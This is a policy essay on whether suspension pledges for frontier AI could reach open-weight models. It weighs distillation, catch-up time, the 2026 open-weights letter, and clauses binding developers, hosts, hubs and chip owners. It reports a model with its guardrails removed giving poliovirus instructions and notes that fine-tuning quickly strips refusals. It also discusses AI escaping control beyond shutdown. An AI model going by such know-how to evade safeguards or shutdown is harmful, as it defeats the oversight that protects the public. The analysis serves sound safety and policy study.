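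Another clue, suggested by The Decoder, is that Kimi K3 does well on general tests and badly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have had few examples of advanced hacking to learn from. This fits distillation but does not prove it, because Chinese models may do worse on difficult work of every kind, including work that no filter blocks. When Artificial Analysis added harder software and science tasks to its index in October, a Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world fell sharply.

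However much distillation contributes, a suspension would interrupt it more completely than anything companies have tried so far, because no one could query the suspended model. Closing accounts has little effect when intermediaries resell access and hide who is asking, and Interconnects judged a complete block almost impossible while the models are on sale. But after a suspension, followers could still train on the answers they had already collected. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, so even a suspension in the first week might come too late to prevent followers from collecting a model's outputs. They could also use existing open models as teachers. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open ones may be easier to learn from.

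According to Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, permanently losing distillation as a shortcut would be a temporary setback. It would hit independent companies hardest and large technology groups less, because the large groups have plenty of their own data. This would still matter for a suspension, which may need only a temporary setback, and Moonshot is among the independent companies.

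### Calculating the time gained

Let *T* be the length of the suspension. Let *C* be the catch-up time, counted from the first day of the suspension until someone publishes an open model as capable as the suspended ones. The suspension keeps that level of capability out of public use for the shorter of the two:

time gained = min(*T*, *C*)

If the catch-up time is 93 days, a figure based on a measured lag between open and closed models, a 60-day suspension gains 60 days. A 183-day suspension gains only 93, because after that anyone can download an equally capable model. The other 90 days would burden the developers without further delaying access to that level of capability.

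Losing the source of distillation changes the result by slowing the followers down. If they progress at a fraction *s* of their previous speed, the catch-up time becomes *C*/*s*. For a suspension of 183 days:

| Followers' speed during the suspension | Catch-up time | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 125% of previous speed | 74 days | 74 days |
| 100% | 93 days | 93 days |
| 75% | 124 days | 124 days |
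| 50% | 186 days | 183 days |

At half speed the followers need 186 days, so the suspension gains the full 183 days. The first row covers the possibility that followers speed up. A suspension would send them customers and revenue, which they could spend on chips. The June order had a similar effect on investors, lifting Z.ai's share price.

The assumption that followers would slow to half speed favours this view. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving does not justify it, because that estimate concerns the computing power needed to train a model from the start, and a follower close to catching up would already have done much of the training. Stored outputs would also delay the slowdown. If followers kept their full speed for the first 30 days and then dropped to half, they would catch up after 156 days, or after 126 days if the stored outputs lasted 60.

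The formula also holds only if danger begins at exactly the level of the suspended models. If it begins lower, followers will reach it sooner. With steady progress, if danger begins halfway between the best open model and the suspended ones, the suspension gains 47 days instead of 93. If open models are already past the dangerous level, the suspension gains no time, however long it lasts.

### Why a measured lag does not predict catch-up time

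A capability lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open models' present level. Catch-up time is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. The two are equal only if open models make that improvement as fast as closed models did.

Open models could take longer to catch up than their current lag if closed models start to improve faster. Researchers measure progress in software engineering by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that this length has been doubling about every four months. If the best closed models began to double it every two months while open models continued at four, a lag of 93 days would take 186 days to make up, because the closed models would have made twice as much progress in the same time. This is a realistic concern if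 AI now speeds up research at the companies with the most chips, as both Amodei and 祁 believe.

The lag also varies because releases are uneven, so it depends partly on who released a model last. On Epoch AI's combined index of more than 50 tests, SCSP shows the Chinese frontier about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points behind that November. A follower might have an equally capable model ready to publish when the suspension starts, and could then catch up in a week. Open-weight models could also take very long to catch up if the companies that match the closed models decide not to publish their weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba and Meta have shown signs of moving towards closed releases.

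tilmanr and Schaeffer raise a more basic problem. Every measured lag comes from a period when followers could query the leading models, and a suspension would end that access. If distillation matters much, past lags therefore probably understate how long catching up would take. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months under chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. A suspension would restrict followers' access to the leading models more severely than such a crackdown, but only temporarily.

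### The copies that are already good enough

The time gained is of little use if models that people have already downloaded can do the harm. These models can already write malicious software, and the institutes that tested Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In a simulated break-in at a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

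A success rate of one in ten offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulation had no defenders. Real defenders would probably notice repeated failures, but a small company may have nobody watching. Operators can also improve a downloaded copy by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, without waiting for a new release.

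Supporters of a closed-model suspension reply that downloaded copies can break into neglected networks with or without one. A suspension is still worthwhile if it reduces the total danger, and the threat from those copies doesn't justify running a closed model that can also take over a well-maintained network. The downloaded copies were not yet good enough for attacks like those in the browser tests, so suspending closed models could have delayed such attacks.

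The argument that suspending only closed models buys time works for dangers that rise steeply with capability, but not for crimes that need only a mediocre model. A suspension gains no time against those crimes and may send more users to unmonitored copies of open-weight models, so it would be hard to justify on these grounds as a response to a wave of simple fraud. The case is much better if new models can find serious weaknesses in widely used software, provided that someone repairs the software before open-weight models catch up.

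The best closed models could help with those repairs only if the pledge let developers keep running them for that purpose. Otherwise, defenders would still have open-weight models, the same models that undermine a suspension. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents in July.

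## The view that open-weight copies should stay outside any pledge

The developers of the models Hugging Face used in July could not have switched them off. Critics of open-weight models see this as the models' main danger, while defenders see it as a protection, since anyone who can turn off an AI service may do so by mistake or for their own advantage. If the defenders are right, a suspension pledge should exclude downloaded copies even if someone finds a way to suspend them remotely.

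*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, describes two ways an emergency stop can fail. In February 2026, travellers at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before anyone pressed the stop button, and he later died. The opposite failure is a needless stop, which can itself injure people on the escalator. Supporters of copies that nobody can switch off are largely concerned with needless or badly prepared stops, while opponents are concerned with dangers that nobody manages to halt.

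### The July 2026 letter

The best-known defence of open-weight models is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Microsoft organised it, and the 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and the Linux Foundation. Three days earlier, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models. According to Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI"), Bessent spoke of sanctions and of making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued against bans and did not discuss suspension.

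OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make the leading closed models, did not sign the letter on the first day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but still not Anthropic or Apple.

Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them, as Shepard (2026) points out. Microsoft rents out computers to run them and is also OpenAI's largest shareholder, a combination that 吕 (2026) describes as a hedge in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* ("Why are OpenAI and Anthropic silent?"). OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not sign, had interests too, since both were preparing to go public and their valuations depended on income from closed models.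 These interests make the number of signatures weak evidence, though they don't refute anyone's argument.

The list also includes Hugging Face and the hosts Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks AI. Any pledge that covered open copies would need help from companies like these. A letter against bans suggests that they would take some persuading to accept a temporary suspension, though it does not commit them to refusing one.

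The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei told the US Congress much the same in 2023. Faisal (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that when a video of that testimony circulated in November 2026, Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to stay in control. So the two camps agree that nobody can recall a published model, but disagree about whether that is worse than letting a few companies decide when everyone's AI stops.

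### Single points of failure and control by users

The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure (parts whose breakdown stops the whole system), because those models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They add that open weights let customers keep control of their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier.

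A reciprocal suspension pledge makes this problem worse for customers. Normally, if one closed service fails, its customers can switch to another, but the pledge is designed to stop all the signatories' services together. After Anthropic withdrew two models in June, Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had never felt what it was like to be on "the side that actually has to face the kill switch".

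Some defenders of open models care more about power than about reliability. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, endorsed the letter, arguing that openness prevents power from becoming concentrated. In August, Sacks wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies thought it was too powerful to concentrate. *分散还是集中？硅谷AI监管之争日渐激烈* ("Disperse or concentrate?") (高雅, 2026) reports that Amodei had already called this a false choice. He argued that open weights only shift power to whoever has the most chips, and that fair procedures would restrain the powerful better, just as courts protect people better than vigilantes do.

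Amodei's point about chips holds for the largest open models, which run on servers that few customers own. During a suspension, their users would depend on cloud companies instead of model developers. The point does not hold for a small model on a hospital's own computer. A pledge could also make an arbitrary suspension less likely by stating who may call one, on what evidence and for how long. But a government can ignore these procedures, and a downloaded copy would still work if the government did so.

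### Inspection by outsiders

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Outsiders can examine how an open model behaves, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. A researcher quoted by 吕 said that outsiders cannot even diagnose a fatal flaw in a closed model.

Huxiu objects that the comparison with source code fails, because a programmer can read code line by line but nobody can read billions of weights that way. The letter's argument therefore shifts from "transparent, therefore safe" to "testable, therefore safe". That is a fair criticism of the analogy, but testing is still very useful. A researcher who has the weights can repeat a test on exactly the same model, record what happens inside it and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. This would be especially useful during a suspension, because outsiders would lose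 access to the closed models just when they wanted to know what had gone wrong. The pledge could solve that problem by giving independent investigators access to the closed models.

The analogy also fails for repairs. When someone finds a hole in open-source software, volunteers publish a fix, and users install it because the hole puts them at risk. If a model's flaw is that it helps people write malicious software, the attacker would have to install the repaired version, and he has every reason to keep the old one. Inspection can make the next model safer and warn honest users, but it does not repair the copies that worry governments most.

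Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the letter three days after the letter appeared. In it, he accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected the claim that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and said the opposite was at least as likely.

### Attackers and defenders

The letter's security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities "so they can detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats". Amodei doubted that wide access to a capability always helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where he feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against the virus would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the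 American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

The signatories and Amodei may each be right about a different field. In computer security, defenders can find weaknesses to repair with the same search that attackers use, and a company can sometimes install the repair within hours. In July, for example, open models helped Hugging Face defend itself against an attack. In biology, a better model helps defenders much less, because they still have to run clinical trials, build factories and vaccinate millions of people. Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply includes measurements, and Amodei wanted to settle the question by testing models before release.

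For a suspension, the narrower question is whether attackers or defenders would lose more if the open copies stopped too. In a wave of cyberattacks, a small company that defends itself with an open model would lose its protection, while criminals would ignore the request. That is a good reason to leave the copies running. A pledge could instead let approved defenders keep using the suspended closed models, but the approved list would probably favour banks and governments over village clinics. If the danger is an engineered virus, defenders would lose nothing comparable, and each capable copy left running would be a gap in the suspension.

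### Bargaining with China on equal terms

Open models might also make an agreement between governments easier to reach. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) made this argument on 24 September, the day Xi Jinping began a visit to the White House. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States proposed joint rules for such models but had none strong enough to be covered, China could see the proposal as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. If both countries had frontier open-weight models, their commitments would be comparable, and an American offer would be more credible.

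Hedlin therefore wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, paid only on delivery. He also wants some government agencies to prefer open American models to closed ones, and closed developers to sell others the right to distil their models. American researchers could then share safety methods for open models with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

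This is an argument for building open models, but it gives little support for leaving them out of every agreement. Hedlin wants the two countries to agree on safety standards and eventually on pacing. They could exchange promises about future models, but neither government could offer to suspend the copies already circulating, however strong its own open models were.

His plan also has a drawback that older bargaining chips did not. A country can dismantle missiles it built as leverage in arms talks once it has a treaty, but it cannot take back published weights. If the talks failed, the world would be left with more capable copies than before. Comparable commitments might be possible without that risk. Amodei's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in every country including China, would apply to America's own closed models and so look less like a trick.

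A suspension would create a different imbalance from the one Hedlin describes. American companies would give up the income from their closed services while Chinese open models remained available. Strong American open models would not restore that income, but some displaced customers would use them instead of Chinese ones. If American developers had also found safeguards that users could not easily remove, those customers would be using safer copies.

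Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting the leading American developers from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security threats. In return, they would regularly release open versions of their models that had passed independent risk evaluations. Developers may need a similar exemption for a reciprocal suspension. If they got it on these terms, they could make the pledge lawfully but would have to keep releasing new copies that it would not cover.

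### Local fallbacks and the cost of a suspension

Suspending an AI system can itself do harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, warns that once AI runs power grids, communications and finance, shutting it down may be impossible without enormous disruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the case for an off switch assumes that using it will not create a greater hazard. Perez reports that S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider such harm before a shutdown.

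Consultants already advise companies to prepare for losing access to a closed model. Pivot Point Security (2026) recommends at least one fallback that no outsider can revoke. The firm argues that a second commercial service is not enough, because the pressure that takes down one leading model can also take down its closest competitor. It cites an event on 20 April when three obvious substitutes failed at once; a downloaded model would have kept running. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* suggests a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models, some of them on the company's own premises.

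This advice is meant to protect the customer. It also suggests an argument about pledges, though this is an inference that does not appear in these sources. Suppose a hospital loses $100,000 a day when its AI services stop, but a local model could do 70% of the work as a fallback and reduce the loss to $30,000 a day. If the hospital can bear a total loss of $3 million, it can get through a suspension of 100 days instead of 30. The figures are invented, but they show how fallbacks could make a suspension cheaper and allow it to last longer. Fallbacks could also make the pledge more credible. Other signatories may doubt that a company would switch off a service patients depend on, but they have less reason to doubt it if the hospital has a substitute.

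Fallbacks do not reduce the developer's losses from a suspension, however, and may increase them if customers stay with a local model that works well. The developer therefore has a new reason to avoid a suspension, even though the public has less reason to oppose one.

Hospitals could also have a fallback without open weights. A pledge could let developers keep older closed models running for essential services, as long as those models did not pose the same danger. Perez calls for fallbacks that do not rely on AI, in case a stop fails. For a hospital, this might mean paper forms and staff who still practise using them. Such a fallback adds no dangerous copies, but it is slower and could become very expensive over several months.

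### When a fallback defeats the suspension

If developers suspend their models because of what those models can do, a fallback with the same capabilities defeats the purpose. A local copy is reliable for a hospital because it needs no connection and no outsider can control it. Those features make it equally reliable for an attacker, and they would also help an AI system that had escaped human control. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. The last resorts it lists for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid.

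The conflict is less severe for most customers, because their fallbacks can be much weaker than the suspended models. A hospital can summarise patients' notes without a model that can break into a browser. The letter recommends specialised models for everyday work and frontier models only for "genuine frontier problems". A pledge could exempt models below a capability threshold and keep most of the benefit of continuity. This does not work for people whose job requires the dangerous capability, such as those who search software for weaknesses. The signatories make their security argument on behalf of these defenders.

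When misuse is the reason for a suspension, the threshold has to be lower, because an attacker may need only a mediocre model. Many useful fallback models would then be above it. Leaving them running still makes sense if defenders depend on them more than attackers do, which is plausible for some cyberattacks but unlikely for biological weapons.

The view is strongest when a fault in one closed model prompts the suspension. Shutting down unrelated open models would then cause disruption without improving safety, though a reciprocal pledge is also least needed in this case. If the fault comes from a training method that many developers share, an open model may have it too, and a hospital that keeps an open model as a fallback would have to test it for the fault beforehand. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, advises them to have a tested recovery path for every AI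 system they depend on and a plan for what staff should do when they can no longer trust its output.

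## The view that a pledge can reach releases, hosts and chips

A pledge to suspend AI systems could cover open-weight models by including the companies that help people run them. A hospital can run such a model on its own server without anyone's permission, but a developer published the weights, a model hub distributed them and a manufacturer supplied the chips. Many other users have no suitable server and pay a host to run the model. None of these companies can switch off every copy, but each could promise to help with a suspension.

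Writers who lean toward this view have mostly proposed laws, treaties or company policies, not suspension pledges. Together, their proposals suggest pledge clauses for developers, hosts, hubs and chip owners, and the same reasoning extends to large users.

| Clause | Who signs | What they promise | Copies that remain outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Developers of capable models | To withhold the weights of any model that tests above an agreed danger level | All models already published, and those of developers who don't sign |
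| Host | Companies that sell access to models on their servers | To stop serving any model on an agreed list | Copies on users' own machines and with other hosts |
| Hub | Websites that distribute weights | To remove listed models and refuse new uploads of them | Copies that people have already downloaded or share elsewhere |
| User | Large companies, universities and public bodies | To stop running listed models | Copies held by small organisations, individuals and criminals |
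| Chip | Owners and makers of AI chips | To keep listed models off large clusters | Copies on small clusters and personal computers |

Only the release clause works before a model is published. The others depend on a list of dangerous models, and someone has to be able to add to it quickly. A pledge could borrow a rule from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of very advanced AI. The draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would let the head of a technical body change certain limits at once in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a council of governments approved it. Under a similar rule, one official could add a model to the list overnight, but keeping it there would require a council's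 approval.

### Withholding dangerous weights

The release clause builds on if-then commitments, which AI companies began to publish in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. Karnofsky called the capability a tripwire. His main example was the ability to guide a malicious person with no relevant expertise through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagined someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggested that a model would cross the tripwire if that person's chance of success with its help were above 10%.

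A closed developer could keep serving such a model if its safeguards reliably blocked that kind of advice and thieves could not steal the weights. Publishing the weights removes both protections, so Karnofsky saw a case for a further promise never to publish a model that had crossed the tripwire. He left the matter open because some dangers might justify tighter security at a closed developer without justifying the loss of an open model's benefits. By that reasoning, the danger level for withholding weights could be higher than the level for adding safeguards, although publication is irreversible, which is a reason to set it lower.

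Testers would have to examine the model as an attacker might use it, without its safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model gave instructions. The instructions may not have worked, but a test of the original model might have recorded only a refusal.

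A model can also seem harmless in testing and become dangerous after someone prompts it better, fine-tunes it or gives it new tools. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore recommends a buffer, so that developers act when a model nears the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it. Published weights call for a larger buffer because the developer can't withdraw them, as it could a closed model, if the model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested.

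Outsiders can still study a model whose weights are withheld from the public. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of release in which a model becomes more widely available as its developer shows that it is safe. They would leave most models fully open. A model that exceeded the safety threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet their users. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights.

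Verified access creates a risk of leaks that the sandbox avoids. If 50 institutions held copies of the weights, and each had an independent 1% chance a year of losing its copy to a thief or a careless employee, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 40%. One leak is enough to make the model open-weight. The sandbox is less useful for research, since some experiments require the weights themselves, but it lets the developer shut off everyone's access at once.

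A developer that withholds a model's weights can still sell access to the model. Under the release clause, a model that would have been open-weight therefore stays closed, and the developer can later suspend it like any other closed model.

### Why developers have to agree in advance

The release clause doesn't cover weights that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues don't ask developers to withdraw existing models, and they expect a credible standard to rate many of them as low-risk. But if one of those models later proves dangerous, a promise about future releases won't stop people from using the copies they already have.

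Scher and colleagues would prefer developers to stop even earlier, before they train a dangerous model. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as further training, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on use to be more invasive than controls on training. A release clause carries more risk because it lets the developer train the model and relies on the developer's security to keep the weights from escaping.

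Agreement is also easier to reach before anyone knows whose model will fail. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that if-then commitments can appeal both to people who expect a dangerous capability soon and to people who doubt it will ever arrive. The doubters expect to pay for little more than testing. After a bad result, the developer of the failed model has already paid to build it, may have announced a release date, and has strong reason to dispute the test. Its rivals have a reason to defend the test because it holds back a competitor. Developers who settle the tests and danger level a year ahead can't shape them around a particular model.

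Even a well-designed clause can fail if one capable developer refuses to sign. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for weapons of mass destruction and DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. The comparison is imperfect, because general tests don't measure knowledge of weapons and Anthropic does not normally publish its weights. But one developer could withhold a dangerous model while another publishes an equally dangerous one.

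The difficulty grows with the number of developers who can reach the danger level. If each has an independent 90% chance of withholding its weights, the chance that all of them do so is 66% with four developers and 35% with ten. Their decisions would probably not be independent, which could make the odds worse. The Carnegie Endowment primer discusses escape clauses that let a company abandon its commitment when a competitor that has not made the commitment is about to build something more capable. If every signatory had such a clause, one developer's refusal could release all of them from their commitments.

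The signatures that matter most are those of Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese companies behind Hedlin's four examples of capable open-weight models. DeepSeek has since moved towards the clause without waiting for the others. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported on 4 December that the company had published a risk-management framework that includes restrictions on opening the weights of future models. The framework is weaker than a promise to others, because DeepSeek can rewrite it whenever it likes, but it makes it harder to argue that no leading open-weight developer would accept a limit.

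There is also an American precedent in OpenAI, which Özcan and colleagues note delayed its open-weight models in 2025 for further safety tests. The release clause differs from the kind of blanket ban that Anthropic and Nvidia oppose because it applies only to models that reach the danger level, but the companies could still disagree about where that level lies.

### Hosts and hubs

Once a developer has published a dangerous model, the companies that distribute and run it matter more than the developer. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wanted a voluntary American programme of safety reviews to include open-weight models, which it apparently excluded. MacCarthy thought the reviews would be ineffective unless the government banned models that failed.

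The usual objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding people. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." MacCarthy replies that people still have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach those services. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use it. Governments also ban guns and pirated films, although some people disobey.

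That reply is too strong. Someone who already has the weights needs no platform, and someone with a suitable machine needs no cloud company. Users can also pass copies directly to one another. But the comparison with piracy is fairer than it may seem, because laws that many people break can still reduce the behavior they ban. Reducing use helps when the danger grows with the number of users, as with fraud or agents that damage systems by accident, but much less when a single determined user could cause a catastrophe.

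Hosts that choose which models to offer could keep the promise easily, because they can remove a model from their menu the same day. Cloud companies also rent out bare servers, where customers install their own software. The company may not know which models are running there, so it would have to inspect its customers' work or rely on a contract that forbids listed models. MacCarthy treats both services as within reach of a ban. A voluntary clause for hosts would probably cover the menu first, and customers could then get around it by renting a server and loading the weights themselves.

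A hub could delete a listed model's page within minutes, but keeping the model off the site would take more work. The hub can automatically block exact copies because they have the same digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this method would miss altered copies. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, far too many for staff to examine by hand. They also describe software that already scans models there for hidden backdoors and other technical threats. Hubs could add a check for listed models to these scans, but recognising altered copies would require a workable definition of a derivative.

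Hosts and hubs would be more effective acting together than either group would be alone. If only the hosts stopped serving the model, customers could download the weights the same day and run them on a rented server. Customers would have little reason to download the weights if the hubs stopped offering them but the hosts kept serving the model.

MacCarthy thinks the real gap is hosts and customers outside American jurisdiction, and he wants to close it through cooperation with China. The two governments already work together against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. For leverage, he would require any model sold in the United States, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules. This could persuade a Chinese developer that wants American customers, but it gives no incentive to a host that serves only people elsewhere and may gain business when the signatories suspend service.

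### Large users

A pledge could ask organisations that run models on their own servers to make a separate promise, though none of these writers proposes one for users. The organisations would keep a record of which models they use and where, stop any that appeared on the list, and have an auditor confirm it. Closed developers could make this a condition of their largest contracts, and governments could require it of their suppliers.

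Few criminals would sign, so the clause would do little against deliberate misuse. It would be more useful against accidents. If a fault in a widely used model made its agents break into other systems, most of the affected agents would be working for ordinary businesses, which would want to stop them. Many businesses might do so without a pledge once they heard of the fault, but the clause would make sure they heard and prepare them to replace the model.

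It would also have to make exceptions for hospitals and others that cannot stop safely, perhaps by giving them a short period to move to a less capable model. Every exception leaves copies running, but the organisations that ask for one would at least be on record, unlike most people who run downloaded models.

### Large clusters of chips

A capable model needs memory and processors wherever it runs, so a pledge could bind the owners of the hardware. Scher and colleagues develop this idea in the most detail, although they designed their proposed treaty to stop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, from being created. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would locate AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and restrict the training of new models, possibly for decades.

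The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP:

- training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring;
- further training of existing models would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP;
- all training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, apart from authorised exceptions.

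The draft does not try to stop people from running models that developers have already released. Scher and colleagues write that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using" these models, but that a treaty can feasibly prevent large modifications to them. The draft would let chip owners keep running existing models under supervision. So even a treaty with inspectors in data centres would leave open-weight models in use, and a suspension clause would have to go further.

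The limits also would not prevent small modifications. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1% of the level at which monitoring begins. At the speed the draft assumes, 16 H100s would finish in about an hour. That much training is more than enough for many attempts to remove a model's refusals. MacCarthy says removing them can sometimes take only minutes.

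Some of the draft's inspection methods would suit a suspension better than others. Connecting chips with slow cables prevents them from training a model efficiently but still lets them run one, so it would not help enforce a suspension. Another method is to make operators declare what their chips have been doing, then repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results match. This might catch an operator who ran a listed model under another name. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to detect the training of a new model than dangerous use of an old one, and say that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to monitor that use. Locks inside the chips might eventually make some inspections unnecessary.

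The draft would leave clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory unmonitored. A compressed trillion-weight model needs only about 500 gigabytes, so it would fit on one server with eight H100s, half the size of the largest unmonitored cluster. The clause would still limit how many agents a person could run at once on such a cluster, so it is better suited to preventing a huge swarm of agents than to stopping one patient attacker.

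The limit would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. Today 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 81 days. Scher and colleagues therefore also ban much AI research in their draft, a step they regard as unfortunate but necessary. A suspension lasting several years might need such a ban, though one of a few weeks could do without it.

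A pledge among companies could not create this system alone. Nvidia could promise to sell large clusters only to customers who accept inspection, but it could not inspect a foreign military data centre or recover chips that smugglers had already sold. The draft relies on governments to do both, and acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### A model released in November

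Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a trillion-weight model on 10 November. On 12 January, outside researchers show that after modest fine-tuning it can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. By then, out of every 100 requests to the model and its derivatives:

- 50 go to hosts that have signed the pledge, including the developer's own service;
- 15 go to hosts that have not signed;
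- 15 come from large users who have signed and run the model themselves;
- 5 come from large users who have not signed;
- 15 run on small clusters and personal computers.

These shares are invented. Suppose also that the pledge's technical body lists the model on the day of the discovery, and that signatories can recognise its derivatives.

All of this use can continue if the release clause is applied in January. The clause only requires the developer to withhold the stronger version it was planning to release in the spring.

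The signatory hosts then stop serving the model. Of their 50 requests, 40 end and 10 move to hosts that have not signed, leaving 60 requests overall. The hubs remove the weights the same day, which ends no existing use but makes it harder for the displaced customers to set up their own copies. When the large users who signed shut down their copies, another 15 requests end and 45 remain.

Thirty of those 45 requests run on large clusters whose operators never signed. If the owners of the chips used for 20 of those 30 have signed and enforce the list, 25 requests remain, 10 on large clusters the pledge doesn't reach and 15 on small machines.

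| Clause | Requests ended | Requests remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Host | 40 | 60 |
| Hub | 0 | 60 |
| User | 15 | 45 |
| Chip | 20 | 25 |

Use has fallen by 75%, but the danger may have fallen by much less. If one of the original 100 requests came from an attacker, and that attacker moved to a small private cluster, the number of attacks would not have changed. If the danger was that agents working for ordinary businesses might attack systems by accident, it would have fallen by about 75% too.

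The clauses would also take effect at different speeds. Hosts and hubs could act within a day, and large users within perhaps a few weeks. The chip clause would take far longer if nobody had prepared for it. Scher and colleagues sketch a timetable in which governments register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of about 1,000 by the tenth, but take until day 100 (22 April, counting from 12 January) to find clusters of about 100. Clusters of 16 would take until the second year.

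A release clause in force in November might have prevented this, but only if the tests had included the kind of fine-tuning that revealed the danger in January. A waiting period would make developers less reliant on those tests. Suppose the clause had required them to offer each new model as a closed service for 90 days before publishing the weights, while approved researchers tried to fine-tune it on the developer's servers. The weights would then have been due for release on 8 February, so when the researchers reported the danger on 12 January, the developer would still have had the only copy and could have switched it off.

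## How well open-weight models could replace the suspended ones

The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one was also roughly ninety days at the start of December 2026, measured on a broad mix of tests. For hacking, the latest estimate of the gap is six to seven months. A company or criminal that lost access to a closed model could therefore find a good substitute for some jobs but a poor one for others.

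### A lag of 93 days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

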